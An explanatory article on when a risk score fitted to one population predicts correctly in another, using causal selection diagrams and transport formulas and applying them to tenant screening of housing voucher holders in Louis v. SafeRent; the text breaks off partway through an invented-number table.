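# When a risk score trained on one population is applied to a population with a different causal structure

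## What it takes for a prediction to hold in another population

A risk score is a number, calculated from a person's features, that ranks or estimates that person's chance of a bad outcome. Landlords use such scores to choose tenants, and hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care. A developer fits the score to records from one group of people, the source population, and somebody then applies it to another group, the target population. Transportability is the branch of causal inference that studies when a finding from the source also holds in the target, with or without a correction. Researchers had already listed many reasons a result might not hold in a new population. In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) instead sought formal assumptions that would justify the transfer if they were true.

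For a risk score, the question is when P*(y|x) equals P(y|x). Here X denotes the features and Y the outcome. P(y|x) is the probability of outcome y among people in the source population with feature value x, and P*(y|x) is the same probability in the target population. The asterisk marks the target throughout.

### The meaning of a feature value

The meaning of a feature value in a population is the outcome risk it indicates there. If 4% of people with a certain blood reading fall ill within a year in one city and 9% do in another, the same reading has a different meaning in each city. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses the term "aggregation bias" for the error of fitting one model to groups in which the probability of the outcome given the features, P(y|x), differs. Its example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels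 seem to differ in complicated ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes, and the complications of diabetes also differ across ethnic groups, so a single model of complications is unlikely to be the best one for any group. Training on equal numbers from each group would not fix this. Similarly, a poor credit record may not indicate the same risk for a renter whose rent is mostly paid by a public agency as it does for other renters.

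Two populations can differ in their mix of features or in how those features relate to the outcome. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) calls the first an X-shift and the second a Y|X-shift. If a specialist clinic sees far more old and diabetic patients than a family doctor does, but an old diabetic patient runs the same risk in both places, the difference is an X-shift. X-shifts are the usual problem in computer vision, because people label a picture of a dog as a dog wherever it comes from. Y|X-shifts are common in tabular data, which most risk scores use, because of missing variables and hidden confounders (unmeasured common causes).

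P(y|x) can change for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) uses the example of an imaginary team deploying a sepsis prediction model to show that a purely statistical description of a shift can be ambiguous about its causal origin. The process that produces the outcome may be different in the new hospital, or it may be the same, with some unrecorded cause now more common among patients who have the feature. Analysts who can measure that cause can often correct for it with a formula, but they can't make such a correction from old data if the process itself has changed. Telling the two situations apart requires a causal model.

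### Mechanisms, graphs and paths

A structural causal model consists of a set of observed variables, a set of unmeasured influences, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the unmeasured influences. Each function is a mechanism that determines one variable's value from its direct causes. *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) gives the example of an internet company that records each customer's age (Z), the format of the advertisement the customer saw (X) and whether the customer bought the product (Y). The first function determines age from unmeasured influences alone. The second determines the format from age and the unmeasured factors in the company's choice. The third determines the purchase from age, format and unmeasured influences on the customer. The model's causal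 graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, which here gives Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. If two variables share an unmeasured cause, a dashed two-headed arc joins them. A missing arrow represents the assumption that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

This is useful for transport because mechanisms are local. For example, the company can change how it picks advertisements without changing how people decide to buy.

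The paths between two variables in a graph show whether they are independent. A path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. In the chain age → income → default, age is associated with default. If there is no other path between them, they are independent among people with the same income, because conditioning on income blocks the path. Conditioning on a common cause also blocks a path. For example, shoe size and vocabulary are associated in children because age affects both, but they are not associated among children of the same age.

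Conditioning on a common effect opens a path that was blocked. Two fair coins are independent, and the path coin 1 → report ← coin 2 is blocked until someone looks at the report. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, mention a witness who testifies that at least one coin shows tails. Given this testimony, the chance that coin 2 shows tails is two in three. If coin 1 then turns out to be heads, coin 2 is certainly tails, so the coins are now dependent. Conditioning on a later consequence of the common effect can also make them dependent. When a set of variables blocks every path between Y and some other variable, Y is independent of that variable given the set.

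A selection diagram is a causal graph with an extra node, S, that represents the difference between the two populations. S has an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ, either in its function or in the distribution of the unmeasured influences on the variable. If the company moves to a country with an older population and nothing else changes, the diagram has S → Z and no other arrow from S. If people there are poorer and buy less at every age, the diagram has S → Y. Moving from the source population to the target means conditioning on a different value of S, so whether a prediction carries over depends on the paths from S to Y.

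Whether a result can be transferred depends on which arrows the analyst leaves out. *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of a Finnish trial of a behavioral program against cognitive decline, whose result somebody wants to apply in the United States. High blood pressure and a gene variant called APOE-ε4 both affect decline, and both differ in frequency between the two populations, so S points at each of them. S does not point at decline itself. Leaving out that arrow means assuming that a Finn and an American with the same blood pressure, gene variant and treatment face the same risk. Mehrotra and colleagues note that leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one. But an analyst who points S at every variable has assumed nothing about what the populations share, and so cannot transfer any result.

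The standard theory also assumes that the two populations share the same variables, the same graph and the same meaning of an intervention, as *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) explains in developing a more general theory. These assumptions are hard to meet when two institutions record different variables.

### When the prediction carries over

The simplest case is the one where the features block every path from S to Y. Then Y is independent of S given X, and

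P*(y|x) = P(y|x).

In the diagram S → X → Y, the target may have many more people with high-risk features, but a given feature value implies the same risk in both populations. In the lecture slides *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim state that the prediction is the same for every pair of models that fit the diagram if and only if the features separate S from Y.

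Adding a feature can make a prediction less likely to hold in another population, as an example from the same slides shows. Let W cause Y and Y cause Z. Y copies W except that it flips with probability 0.2, and Z copies Y with the same error rate. In the source, a person with W = 1 and Z = 1 has Y = 1 with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Now suppose that in the target Z records the opposite of Y, again with an error rate of 0.2, and everything else is unchanged. The probability for a person with W = 1 and Z = 1 is then 0.5, because the two features are equally strong evidence for opposite values of Y. A prediction from W alone gives 0.8 in both populations. Including Z improves accuracy in the source, but the resulting prediction doesn't hold in the target. This is the coin effect again, since Z is a common effect of Y and S, and conditioning on it opens the path Y → Z ← S.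 Any feature that arises after the outcome, or because of it, carries this risk.

Even where P(y|x) stays the same, a fitted score only approximates it. A straight line fitted to a curved relation may do well where most source people lie and badly where most target people lie. Average error can therefore rise or fall a great deal with no change in how the outcome arises, because the target has more or fewer of the people for whom the model errs. For this reason, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, treat transferring the model and transferring its measured accuracy as separate tasks. To correct for the difference between populations, they weight each source record by the odds that a person with those features belongs to the target.

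Often X alone does not block the paths from S, but X together with some further variable Z does. For any Z whatever, the rules of probability give

P*(y|x) = Σz P*(y|x,z) P*(z|x),

an average of the risks at each value of Z, weighted by how common that value is among target people with features x. If Y is independent of S given X and Z, the risks inside the sum are the same in both populations, and the source values can stand in for them:

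P*(y|x) = Σz P(y|x,z) P*(z|x).

This is a transport formula. Its first factor is estimated from source records, which include outcomes. Estimating the second factor requires data on X and Z from the target population, but not outcomes.

Invented numbers for the advertising company illustrate the formula. Suppose that in both countries, 10% of young customers and 30% of old customers who see a video advertisement buy. In the source country, 80% of those who see the video are young, so the overall purchase rate among viewers is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. In the target country, only 40% of viewers are young, so the rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. The rate differs even though viewers of the same age are equally likely to buy in both countries. If the company had not recorded age, it would see a Y|X-shift and might well conclude, wrongly, that the new customers have different tastes.

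Sometimes very little target data is needed. Correa and Bareinboim point out that if only the age distribution differs, a census of ages in the new country is enough, because the company already knows how often each age group sees each format and can combine this with the census to compute P*(z|x). If the company has instead changed how it assigns formats, it needs the new assignment rule. Correa and Bareinboim also give a procedure that takes the causal diagrams of the two populations and a list of the variables on which target data exist, and returns a formula whenever there is one. If it returns none, no formula can be derived from those inputs, and the analyst needs other data or stronger assumptions.

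The formula also needs overlap, which means that every combination of x and z in the target must also occur in the source. Without it, P(y|x,z) is missing for some people, and the score's output for them is extrapolation. Extrapolation worked in one simulation by Mehrotra and colleagues, where the estimates stayed unbiased despite poor overlap, but only because the equation they fitted had the same form as the one that had generated the data, which nobody can be sure of with real people.

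Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, describe overlap as testable in principle, though hard to test with many features. They call the independence of Y and S given the features uncertain and sometimes controversial in practice. This independence can't be tested without outcomes from the target population, however much feature data is available, so the assumption has to rest on knowledge of how the outcome comes about.

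Simulations by Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that, when choosing variables for Z, whether a variable affects the outcome matters more than whether it differs between the populations. Adding causes of the outcome made estimates more precise, even when those causes did not differ, whereas adding variables that differed but did not affect the outcome made estimates noisier. The simulations concern treatment effects and leave out variables that the treatment affects, so for risk scores this is a rule of thumb at most.

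### When the outcome's own mechanism differs

If S points directly at Y, no set of features can block the path, because there is nothing between S and Y to condition on. In the earlier example, Y copies W with a 20% error. Suppose W is the only feature used to predict Y. If the target works like the source, the probability that Y = 1 when W = 1 is 0.8. If Y copies the opposite of W in the target, that probability is 0.2. The distribution of W is the same in both cases, so an analyst who has target data on W but not on Y cannot tell which one is real.

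This is a failure of identification. A quantity is identified when the data and assumptions fix a single value for it, so any two models consistent with both must give the same value. Here two models agree on everything observed but give different values, so more source data would not help. Correa and Bareinboim conclude that the advertising company whose new customers buy differently must learn P*(y|x) "from scratch" in the new country.

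Further assumptions can help. If the target data also covered Z, and Z's mechanism were known to be unchanged, the analyst could detect the reversal from the relation between W and Z. Another route is to assume a limit on how far the risks differ. In the 2023 paper, Steingrimsson and colleagues assume that the odds of the outcome in the target are a fixed multiple of the odds in the source for people with the same features. With a multiple of 1, the prediction carries over. With a multiple of 2, a 10% risk in the source becomes about 18% in the target, and with a multiple of one half it becomes about 5%. The analyst cannot estimate the multiple from the data, so they recompute the model's error over a plausible range of multiples, which they can choose using outside knowledge of how common the outcome is in the target. Narrowing the answer to a range rather than a single value is called partial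 identification, and related work puts bounds on a model's error in unseen populations.

### Los Angeles and New York

The theory grew up around a neighboring problem, how to carry the effect of a treatment from an experiment to a new population. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when an experimenter sets X to x for everybody, as opposed to observing who happens to have x. Let Z be characteristics that people have before treatment, and suppose that Y is independent of S given X and Z once all arrows into X are gone from the diagram. Then

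P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x),z) P*(z).

The formula for transporting an effect uses the weights P*(z), whereas the formula for predictions uses P*(z|x), because a value that the experimenter assigns carries no information about the person who gets it. For the same reason, a difference in who receives treatment (S → X) does not prevent an effect from being transported, but it can change a prediction, as the company's new rule for assigning advertisements does. The smallest diagram in which an effect cannot be transported has S → Y, X → Y and an unmeasured common cause of X and Y.

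Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the formula and its misuse with a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to apply in New York City. The trial gives results for each level of a variable Z, which has a different distribution in New York. In a version with invented numbers, 40% of treated people with Z = 1 recover, compared with 80% of those with Z = 0. Half the people in Los Angeles have Z = 1, as do 80% of people in New York.

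Let Z be age, with Z = 1 for the old. The diagram has S → Z, and age affects recovery, so reweighting by age is correct. The recovery rate under treatment is 60% in Los Angeles, and the expected rate in New York is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%.

Now let Z be language skill, with Z = 1 for high skill. Skill affects neither treatment nor recovery; it matters only because it is correlated with age, which neither study measured. Suppose the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age. S then points only at skill. The numbers in the data are the same as when Z was age, but New Yorkers are now no older than Angelenos, so their recovery rate under treatment is 60%, and the reweighting that was correct for age would introduce an error of twelve points.

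New Yorkers may instead be older, with skill depending on age just as it does in Los Angeles. Then 60% is wrong because age affects recovery. Reweighting by skill is also wrong, because people at a given skill level are older on average than in Los Angeles. No formula is valid without a measurement of age. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) stress that two diagrams can be statistically indistinguishable while only one of them permits transport, which is why they call transportability a causal notion, not a statistical one.

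What happens within a skill level matters most for risk scores. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, observe that a New Yorker at a given skill level is likely to belong to a quite different age group from an Angeleno at the same level. In symbols,

P*(y|do(x),z) = Σage P(y|do(x),age) P*(age|z).

When two cities differ only in how people acquire language skill, the average effect across the city carries over, but the effect at each skill level does not. This is because the effect at each age is the same in both cities, while the mix of ages at each skill level differs. Many of a risk score's features, like language skill but unlike age, result from a person's earlier circumstances. Such a feature can indicate something different about a person in a new population even if the causes of the outcome are the same.

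Pearl and Bareinboim add a case in which Z is a biological marker that the treatment changes, such as cholesterol, which in turn affects heart disease. If the cities differ only in how the marker responds to treatment, and the marker and the treatment have no unmeasured common cause, the right weights are P*(z|x), the distribution of the marker among New Yorkers who take the treatment. Pearl (2012) compares the formulas for age, language skill and the marker in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, and all three differ.

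### Ranking and calibration

A score can have good discrimination in the target population but poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is correct ranking, meaning that people who go on to have the outcome score higher than people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores above a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration means that predicted risks agree with observed frequencies, so that one in ten people with a predicted risk of 10% has the outcome. An emergency room deciding whom to see first depends mostly on ranking, while a doctor deciding whether a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease justifies treatment needs calibration.

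Van Amsterdam (2024) proves in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that ranking and calibration respond to different changes. Ranking depends on how the features are distributed among people with the outcome and among people without it, P(x|y), while calibration depends on P(y|x). In a prognosis, the features cause a later outcome (S → X → Y, where S is the population). If the populations differ in their mix of features, P(y|x) does not change, so a perfectly calibrated score stays calibrated as long as the new population's feature values also occur in the original one. Its AUC will usually change, since a population in which everyone's risk is close to 50% is hard to rank. In a diagnosis, the disease causes the features, which are its symptoms, and the populations differ in how common the disease is (S → Y → X). P(x|y) and the AUC then stay the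 same, but calibration fails. For example, if a test is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, a positive result means a 90% chance of disease when half the patients are sick, but about 8% when one in a hundred is.

Evidence from real models supports only the claim about discrimination, and that support is weak. Van Amsterdam reanalyzed 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models and found that the relative change in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of those validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration. Real scores also mix causes with symptoms, and neither guarantee holds for such scores.

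According to van Amsterdam, finding both ranking and calibration unchanged at a new site mostly shows that the site resembles the old one, though developers normally welcome this result. If only one of them changes, that is better evidence that the model is robust, because it has then been tested on a population that differs from the original.

Neither guarantee holds when the arrow from S points to the effect, which is the outcome in a prognosis or the symptoms in a diagnosis. The ranking may still happen to be correct. If everyone's odds are twice as high in the target population, the score still ranks people correctly, but every predicted probability is too low. If the odds differ only for people with a certain feature value, the ranking can also be wrong. Multiplying all the predicted odds by one constant corrects the probabilities in the first case, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking.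 Finding that constant requires outcome data from the target population, or at least a reliable estimate of how common the outcome is there.

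## Tenant screening scores and renters with housing vouchers

In May 2022 two renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent Solutions, a company that sells landlords a risk score for rental applicants. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas are Black women who pay part of their rent with a housing voucher, a federal subsidy for low-income tenants, and landlords had rejected both after a low SafeRent Score. They argued in part that a poor credit record is a weak predictor of whether a landlord will get the rent when a public agency pays most of it. If so, P(y|x), here the probability that the rent is paid given an applicant's record, differs between voucher holders and other renters, and a score fitted to renters in general is not valid for voucher holders. The parties in *Louis v. SafeRent* settled in 2024 without a trial, so no court decided whether the argument was right.

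### How the score works

The National Consumer Law Center (2022), which represented the plaintiffs, describes the score in their amended complaint. These are allegations, though many quote SafeRent's marketing. Each applicant gets a score from 200 to 800, with higher scores meaning lower "lease performance risk". SafeRent calculates it from credit bureau data and credit scores, bankruptcy records, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history. It keeps the weights and specific data sources secret. The calculation leaves out the voucher. Credit files also contain no income or savings, so they show how a person handled past debts but not what that person can afford now.

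The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) found that screening reports and risk scores overwhelmingly leave out past rent payments, although these seem highly relevant to a landlord's decision. SafeRent claims to use some rental payment data, but the plaintiffs reply that these data miss most rental transactions. Eviction records are easier for screening companies to get, but they are not very reliable. The CFPB cites a study of 3.6 million eviction court records in which 22% of state cases were ambiguous or false.

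The landlord chooses a minimum score in consultation with SafeRent. If the minimum is 500, an applicant who scores 499 is rejected. A landlord can also set a middle band, such as 450 to 499, and accept applicants in it on conditions, usually a higher security deposit. SafeRent returns the score and an "approve" or "deny" message, and according to the plaintiffs, the landlord sees none of the credit or eviction records behind it. One property manager described the job as sending the applicant's details and waiting "for a passing score".

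SafeRent markets the score as a ranking. According to its promotional material, landlords can generally expect an applicant with a 395 to outperform one with a 385. But a landlord who rejects everyone below 500 also needs a score of 480 to mean about the same risk for every applicant. The score could rank voucher holders correctly among themselves while the cut-off is still too high or too low for them.

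The calculation includes credit scores, and most credit scoring models estimate how likely a borrower is, relative to other borrowers, to fall 90 or more days behind on a loan within the next two years. This differs from missing rent, as the plaintiffs emphasize, but the two are related enough that a score built to predict one may still help predict the other, and SafeRent says it selects and weights its factors by how well they predict lease performance. It matters more whose leases the company used. SafeRent does not disclose its data, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those leases involved a voucher.

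### Who pays the rent under a voucher

Local housing authorities run the voucher program with federal money. Applicants must have a low income, at most 80% of the area median and often at most 50% or 30%. The authority sets a "payment standard" that reflects local rents. If the rent is no higher than the standard, the tenant generally pays 30% of adjusted monthly income and the authority pays the rest directly to the landlord. Adjusted income is income after deductions for things like dependents, child care and some medical costs. A tenant who picks a more expensive apartment pays a larger share, which must stay below 40% of adjusted income.

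Suppose a voucher holder has an adjusted income of $1,400 a month and rents an apartment for $1,600. The tenant owes $420 and the housing authority pays $1,180. If the tenant loses a job and adjusted income falls to $700, the authority lowers the tenant's share to $210 and pays $1,390. A renter without a voucher who lost the same income would still owe the full $1,600. In 2021, Massachusetts voucher holders paid an average of $423 a month for rent and utilities, while housing authorities paid landlords an average of $1,159, or about 73% of the total.

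The plaintiffs also cite a hardship exemption, but they overstate its effect when they say it eliminates the landlord's risk of losing rent. The exemption applies to the minimum rent, which is a floor of at most $50 a month that a housing authority may charge a family even when 30% of its income comes to less. A family in hardship can ask the authority to suspend the floor, starting the following month. This helps people with almost no income, but for everyone else the protection comes from recalculating the tenant's share of the rent, and the tenant still has to report the loss of income and pay the new amount.

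### Two rejected applications

Louis applied in 2021 for an apartment at Granada Highlands, a complex in Malden run by Metropolitan Management Group. Her voucher covers about 69% of her rent. On May 27, Metropolitan told her that her SafeRent Score was below its minimum. Fortune (2024) reported that she had already given notice to her previous landlord and was looking after her granddaughter. She sent Metropolitan references from two landlords to show that, despite her credit history, she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years. Metropolitan answered that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. Louis moved to an apartment with fewer amenities in an area with more crime. She says it costs her $200 more a month.

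Another company, Corcoran Management, rejected Douglas, whose voucher covers about 57% of her rent, over her credit history and a landlord-tenant court record. She explained that the eviction on her record happened because a landlord wanted the unit for a relative, and that she had more than 26 years of good history with another landlord. Her first appeal failed, but Corcoran accepted her after a local housing group took up the case.

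Louis's references were directly relevant to what the landlord wanted to predict. Her history shows that a person can have poor credit and still pay the rent reliably, but one or two such cases cannot show how common this is among voucher holders. Landlords who follow the score's cut-off don't find out either, because they never rent to people like Louis and so never collect the payment records that might show the cut-off to be a mistake.

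### Whether poor credit predicts missed rent

The plaintiffs argue that credit history predicts rent payment poorly for all tenants, and especially poorly for voucher holders. People put rent ahead of other bills. In a 2019 Federal Reserve survey, 45% of those who expected to put off at least one bill said it would be a credit card bill, and 23% said rent or mortgage. Among consumers in general, the figures were 7% and 4%. A voucher covers most of the rent, and the tenant's share shrinks when their income falls. In a statement filed in the case, the Justice Department summarized the plaintiffs' claim that SafeRent ignores a "highly-relevant factor", since vouchers make tenants more likely to pay.

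SafeRent Solutions (2022) argued in its motion to dismiss that voucher holders still owe the landlord some rent. It cited the plaintiffs' own figure of $423 a month and a 2005 decision in which a New Jersey court thought it reasonable for a landlord to worry that a subsidized tenant with poor credit "might avoid the rent obligation". The hardship exemption does not help a landlord whose tenant does not request it in time or does not get it. SafeRent also relied on a handbook from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that lets owners check applicants' credit and reject those with poor records. HUD wrote the handbook for owners of subsidized buildings, who are in a different program from vouchers, although their tenants also pay a share of the rent tied to their income.

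SafeRent also argues that approved voucher holders may have better credit than low-income people in general, because housing authorities may themselves turn people away for bad credit. This is a fair objection to the plaintiffs' statistics, which describe low-income people and neighborhoods, not voucher holders. But it only concerns how common poor credit is among voucher holders and doesn't address what poor credit means for those who have it.

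SafeRent's trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association, defended the company in its *Memorandum in Support of Defendant SafeRent Solutions, LLC’s Motion to Dismiss* (2023), arguing that scores are more consistent than a landlord's personal judgment and leave less room for prejudice. It cited a 2013 study by Experian, a credit bureau, in which rental applicants with credit scores from 501 to 699 were seven times as likely to default on a lease as applicants with scores of 700 or more. Even allowing for Experian's interest in selling credit reports, a difference this large is hard to reconcile with the plaintiffs' broader claim that credit scores are of little use in predicting rent payment in general. But the figure is for rental applicants as a whole, the source population, and the parties dispute whether it holds for voucher holders.

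The Consumer Data Industry Association made a more precise case for credit checks a few months later in its *Comment to Tenant Screening Request for Information* (2023), which told federal regulators that credit and eviction records give insight into whether people will be "able and willing" to meet their lease obligations. A voucher mostly affects the ability to pay. If people usually get poor credit because they lost a job or had a medical bill they couldn't pay, a voucher holder with poor credit may be hardly riskier than one with good credit, because the housing authority now absorbs much of that kind of shock. If poor credit more often comes from a habit of paying late or not at all, it still helps predict whether the tenant will pay the $423. Even then, voucher holders have a reason to pay that other renters lack, because they can also lose the voucher if a landlord evicts them for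 a serious breach of the lease.

The two sides were also partly arguing about different outcomes. SafeRent was concerned with whether tenants pay their share of the rent, and the plaintiffs with how much of the landlord's income is at risk. On the Massachusetts averages, a voucher holder who pays nothing costs the landlord about a quarter of the monthly rent, while a renter without a voucher would cost the landlord all of it. A score could therefore be right about the chance of a missed payment and still exaggerate the expected loss. SafeRent also advertises that people with high scores take care of the property and stay longer, and a voucher does not obviously make a tenant more careful.

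The plaintiffs, citing HUD data, say that the average voucher holder in Massachusetts has rented the same unit for more than 21 years. They also say in their complaint that about 7% of voucher holders moved in the past year, which would suggest stays of around 14 years if that rate were steady. Most landlords would welcome stays of either length, but neither figure shows whether voucher holders with poor credit stay as long as other voucher holders.

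Neither the Experian study nor the Federal Reserve survey shows how often voucher holders at each level of credit score fall behind on their own share of the rent or face eviction for it, which is the comparison that matters most here. If the rate hardly changed as scores fell, the plaintiffs would be right about voucher holders, even if credit scores work well for other renters. If it rose steeply, SafeRent would have a case for checking voucher holders' credit, though the cut-off might still need to be lower for them.

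### The ruling and the settlement

The lawsuit concerned disparate impact more than prediction. A disparate impact claim challenges a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. The plaintiffs alleged that the median credit score in October 2021 was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. They based their race claims on the federal Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law. They based their claim on behalf of all voucher holders on Massachusetts law, which bars landlords from discriminating against people for receiving housing assistance.

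In July 2023, District Judge Kelley let these claims go ahead (*Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2023). At that stage, a judge must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decides only whether they make a plausible case. Kelley rejected SafeRent's argument that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords make the decisions. On the facts alleged, SafeRent alone controlled how it calculated the scores, landlords could not change the method, and Metropolitan had told Louis that it could not override the result.

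On disparate impact, Kelley reasoned that if a lower credit score makes a rejection more likely, and if Black people, Hispanic people and voucher holders more often have low credit scores, then a policy that relies on credit scores will reject them more often. Kelley added that the risk is greater when the policy ignores how a voucher improves a tenant's ability to pay. SafeRent had objected that credit history is only one input and that the plaintiffs did not know how heavily it was weighted. Kelley did not hold this against them, because SafeRent keeps the weights secret. Kelley left two issues for later, which input caused any disparity and the significance of HUD's guidance on credit checks. But Kelley dismissed the plaintiffs' consumer protection claims against SafeRent because they had not alleged conduct bad enough to count as unfair under that law.

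A disparate impact claim does not require the score to be inaccurate. A well-calibrated score can lead to more rejections in one group because its members have a higher risk, and equal rejection rates do not show that a score is well calibrated. Accuracy becomes important when the defendant has to justify using the score. Anticipating that step, the plaintiffs had argued that no business need could justify using credit history to screen people when a public agency pays most of their rent. At trial, both sides would have needed evidence on this point.

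It is not clear who would have won. Six days before Kelley's ruling, a federal judge in Connecticut, Bryant (2023), decided *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, a case against the same company under its former name. That case had also survived a motion to dismiss, but after a full trial Bryant found for the company on the fair housing claims because the evidence did not show that the company itself had made housing unavailable. The case involved a different screening product, and Kelley noted that the facts differed too.

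The parties to *Louis* signed a settlement in March 2024. Greater Boston Legal Services (2024) announced the next month that the court had certified the classes of renters who could benefit. The court gave final approval on November 20. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for renters with vouchers whom landlords had rejected over their scores. The court awarded $1.1 million in legal fees and costs, and $10,000 each to Louis and Douglas.

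SafeRent also agreed to change its product for at least five years. Unless civil rights experts have first validated its model as fair, it may give landlords only background information about applicants with vouchers, with no score or recommendation to accept or reject them. It must also train its customers in the limits of its scores for voucher holders. Validating a model as fair need not involve testing whether its score predicts missed rent among voucher holders, and a model might pass one test and fail the other. The terms restrict what SafeRent sends out, so a landlord can still read the background information and turn the applicant down.

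### How many voucher holders would fail a screening

SafeRent is one of many screening companies, and landlords often publish their own criteria. *Choice denied* (Gade and Hangen, 2025) estimates how these criteria affect voucher holders, who number more than 2.5 million households nationally. It concludes that criteria on credit scores, bankruptcies and debt may exclude about one in ten voucher holders.

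*Tenant Screening Practices Can Unnecessarily Prevent Voucher Holders from Renting* (Colón-Bermúdez, 2025) simulated how landlords would screen households in the 2019 Survey of Consumer Finances, a national survey of assets and debts. The screening criteria came from 1,227 landlord documents gathered from property management platforms. The study had to estimate each household's credit score with a machine learning model. It then calculated how often a landlord would reject the household, ask for a larger deposit or want a further review, and counted all three as "non-acceptance".

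| Group in the simulation | Non-acceptance under all criteria | Non-acceptance under the credit score minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Renters with subsidies | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Renters eligible for a voucher but without one | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| Other renters | 45.3% | 5.7% |

Voucher holders pass the simulated screening much more often than other renters, and nearly all of the difference comes from one criterion, the ratio of rent to income. *Researchers Assess Impact of Tenant Screening Practices on Housing Choice Voucher Holders* (Harati, 2025) reports that this ratio alone would exclude 39% of other renters but fewer than 1% of voucher holders. The simulation by So and colleagues assumes that voucher holders pay 30% of their income in rent and that landlords count only this share. A landlord who compared the full rent with the tenant's income would reject far more voucher holders. The simulated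 landlords adjust the income test for the voucher but leave the credit score minimum unchanged, and that minimum excludes voucher holders about as often as other renters.

Some landlords also require applicants to have a fixed sum, commonly $800 a month, left over after rent and debt payments. Harati reports that 28.4% of renters with vouchers and 50.5% of those eligible for one would fail this test. These figures are much higher than the overall rates in the table, presumably because those rates average over all the documents and many landlords have no such rule. The requirement is hard for people with low incomes to meet, even when they can easily afford their rent.

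So and colleagues simulated rejections and did not observe any actual ones. The survey does not separate voucher holders from people in public housing, and a larger deposit is a milder outcome than a refusal. The most important limitation for prediction is that the simulation has no data on who later paid the rent. It can show that landlords' criteria would exclude a tenth of voucher holders, but not whether those people would have paid. Colón-Bermúdez treats it as settled that they would, because the voucher "guarantees rent payment". However, the voucher guarantees only the housing authority's share of the rent, and So and colleagues write more carefully of a guaranteed portion.

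### Rules that replace the credit record

The plaintiffs in *Louis* suggested that SafeRent could instead ignore debts unrelated to renting, or use them only for applicants without landlord references. Either rule would have let Louis's 16 years of payments count for more than her old debts.

Under California's SB 267, in force since January 2024, a landlord may not use the credit history of an applicant with a government rent subsidy without first offering the option to submit other evidence of being able to pay the tenant's share of the rent, such as benefit payments, pay records or bank statements. If the applicant does, the landlord must consider that evidence instead of the credit history. This replaces one feature with another and also changes the outcome the landlord is supposed to predict, from payment of the full rent to payment of the tenant's share.

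This fits the way a voucher works, since a few months of bank statements are direct evidence of whether an applicant can pay $420. They are weaker evidence of willingness to pay. The new evidence also comes without a score, so the landlord has to interpret it, and the trade association's warning about inconsistent personal judgments applies. Because applicants choose whether to show their credit history, those with good credit will tend to show it, and a landlord may draw conclusions about those who don't.

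In 2022, the District of Columbia barred landlords from rejecting voucher holders for a low or missing credit score. Laws of this kind go further than a general ban on refusing vouchers. Golluber (2026) observes in *Credit Screenings* that credit checks keep many voucher holders out even where such a ban exists, because a landlord can accept vouchers in principle and still reject most of the people who have them.

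In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave the subject to the courts. Removing them would not by itself end cases like *Louis*, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Kelley found the claims in *Louis* plausible based on that decision and other case law, not on HUD's regulations. The Act does not protect voucher holders as such, so claims based on voucher status will continue to depend on state and local law.

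## The voucher case worked through as a transport problem

A landlord who screens a voucher holder by credit score transfers the score to a new outcome and a new population. Developers fit most credit scores to loan defaults, but the landlord wants to predict missed rent. The population changes from renters who owe the full rent to renters who owe only part of it, and the amount they owe falls when their income falls.

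Either transfer can fail while the other succeeds, but the change of outcome is much easier to check. Landlords hold payment records for large numbers of unsubsidized tenants, so a developer can refit the score to missed rent and test how well it predicts. Selection diagrams don't help much with the change of outcome, because they compare two populations on the same outcome. Even if the refitted score gives the right risk of missed rent for every unsubsidized renter, it may still give the wrong risk for voucher holders.

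### An example with invented numbers

Suppose credit records are either poor or good, and tenants miss rent only if their income drops during the lease. Income drops for 30% of tenants with poor credit and 10% of tenants with good credit. Tenants who owe the full rent miss it after 50% of these drops. Voucher holders, whose share of the rent the housing authority recalculates, miss it after 10%. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

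| | Chance of an income drop | Risk of missed rent without a voucher | Risk of missed rent with a voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor credit | 30% | 15% | 3% |
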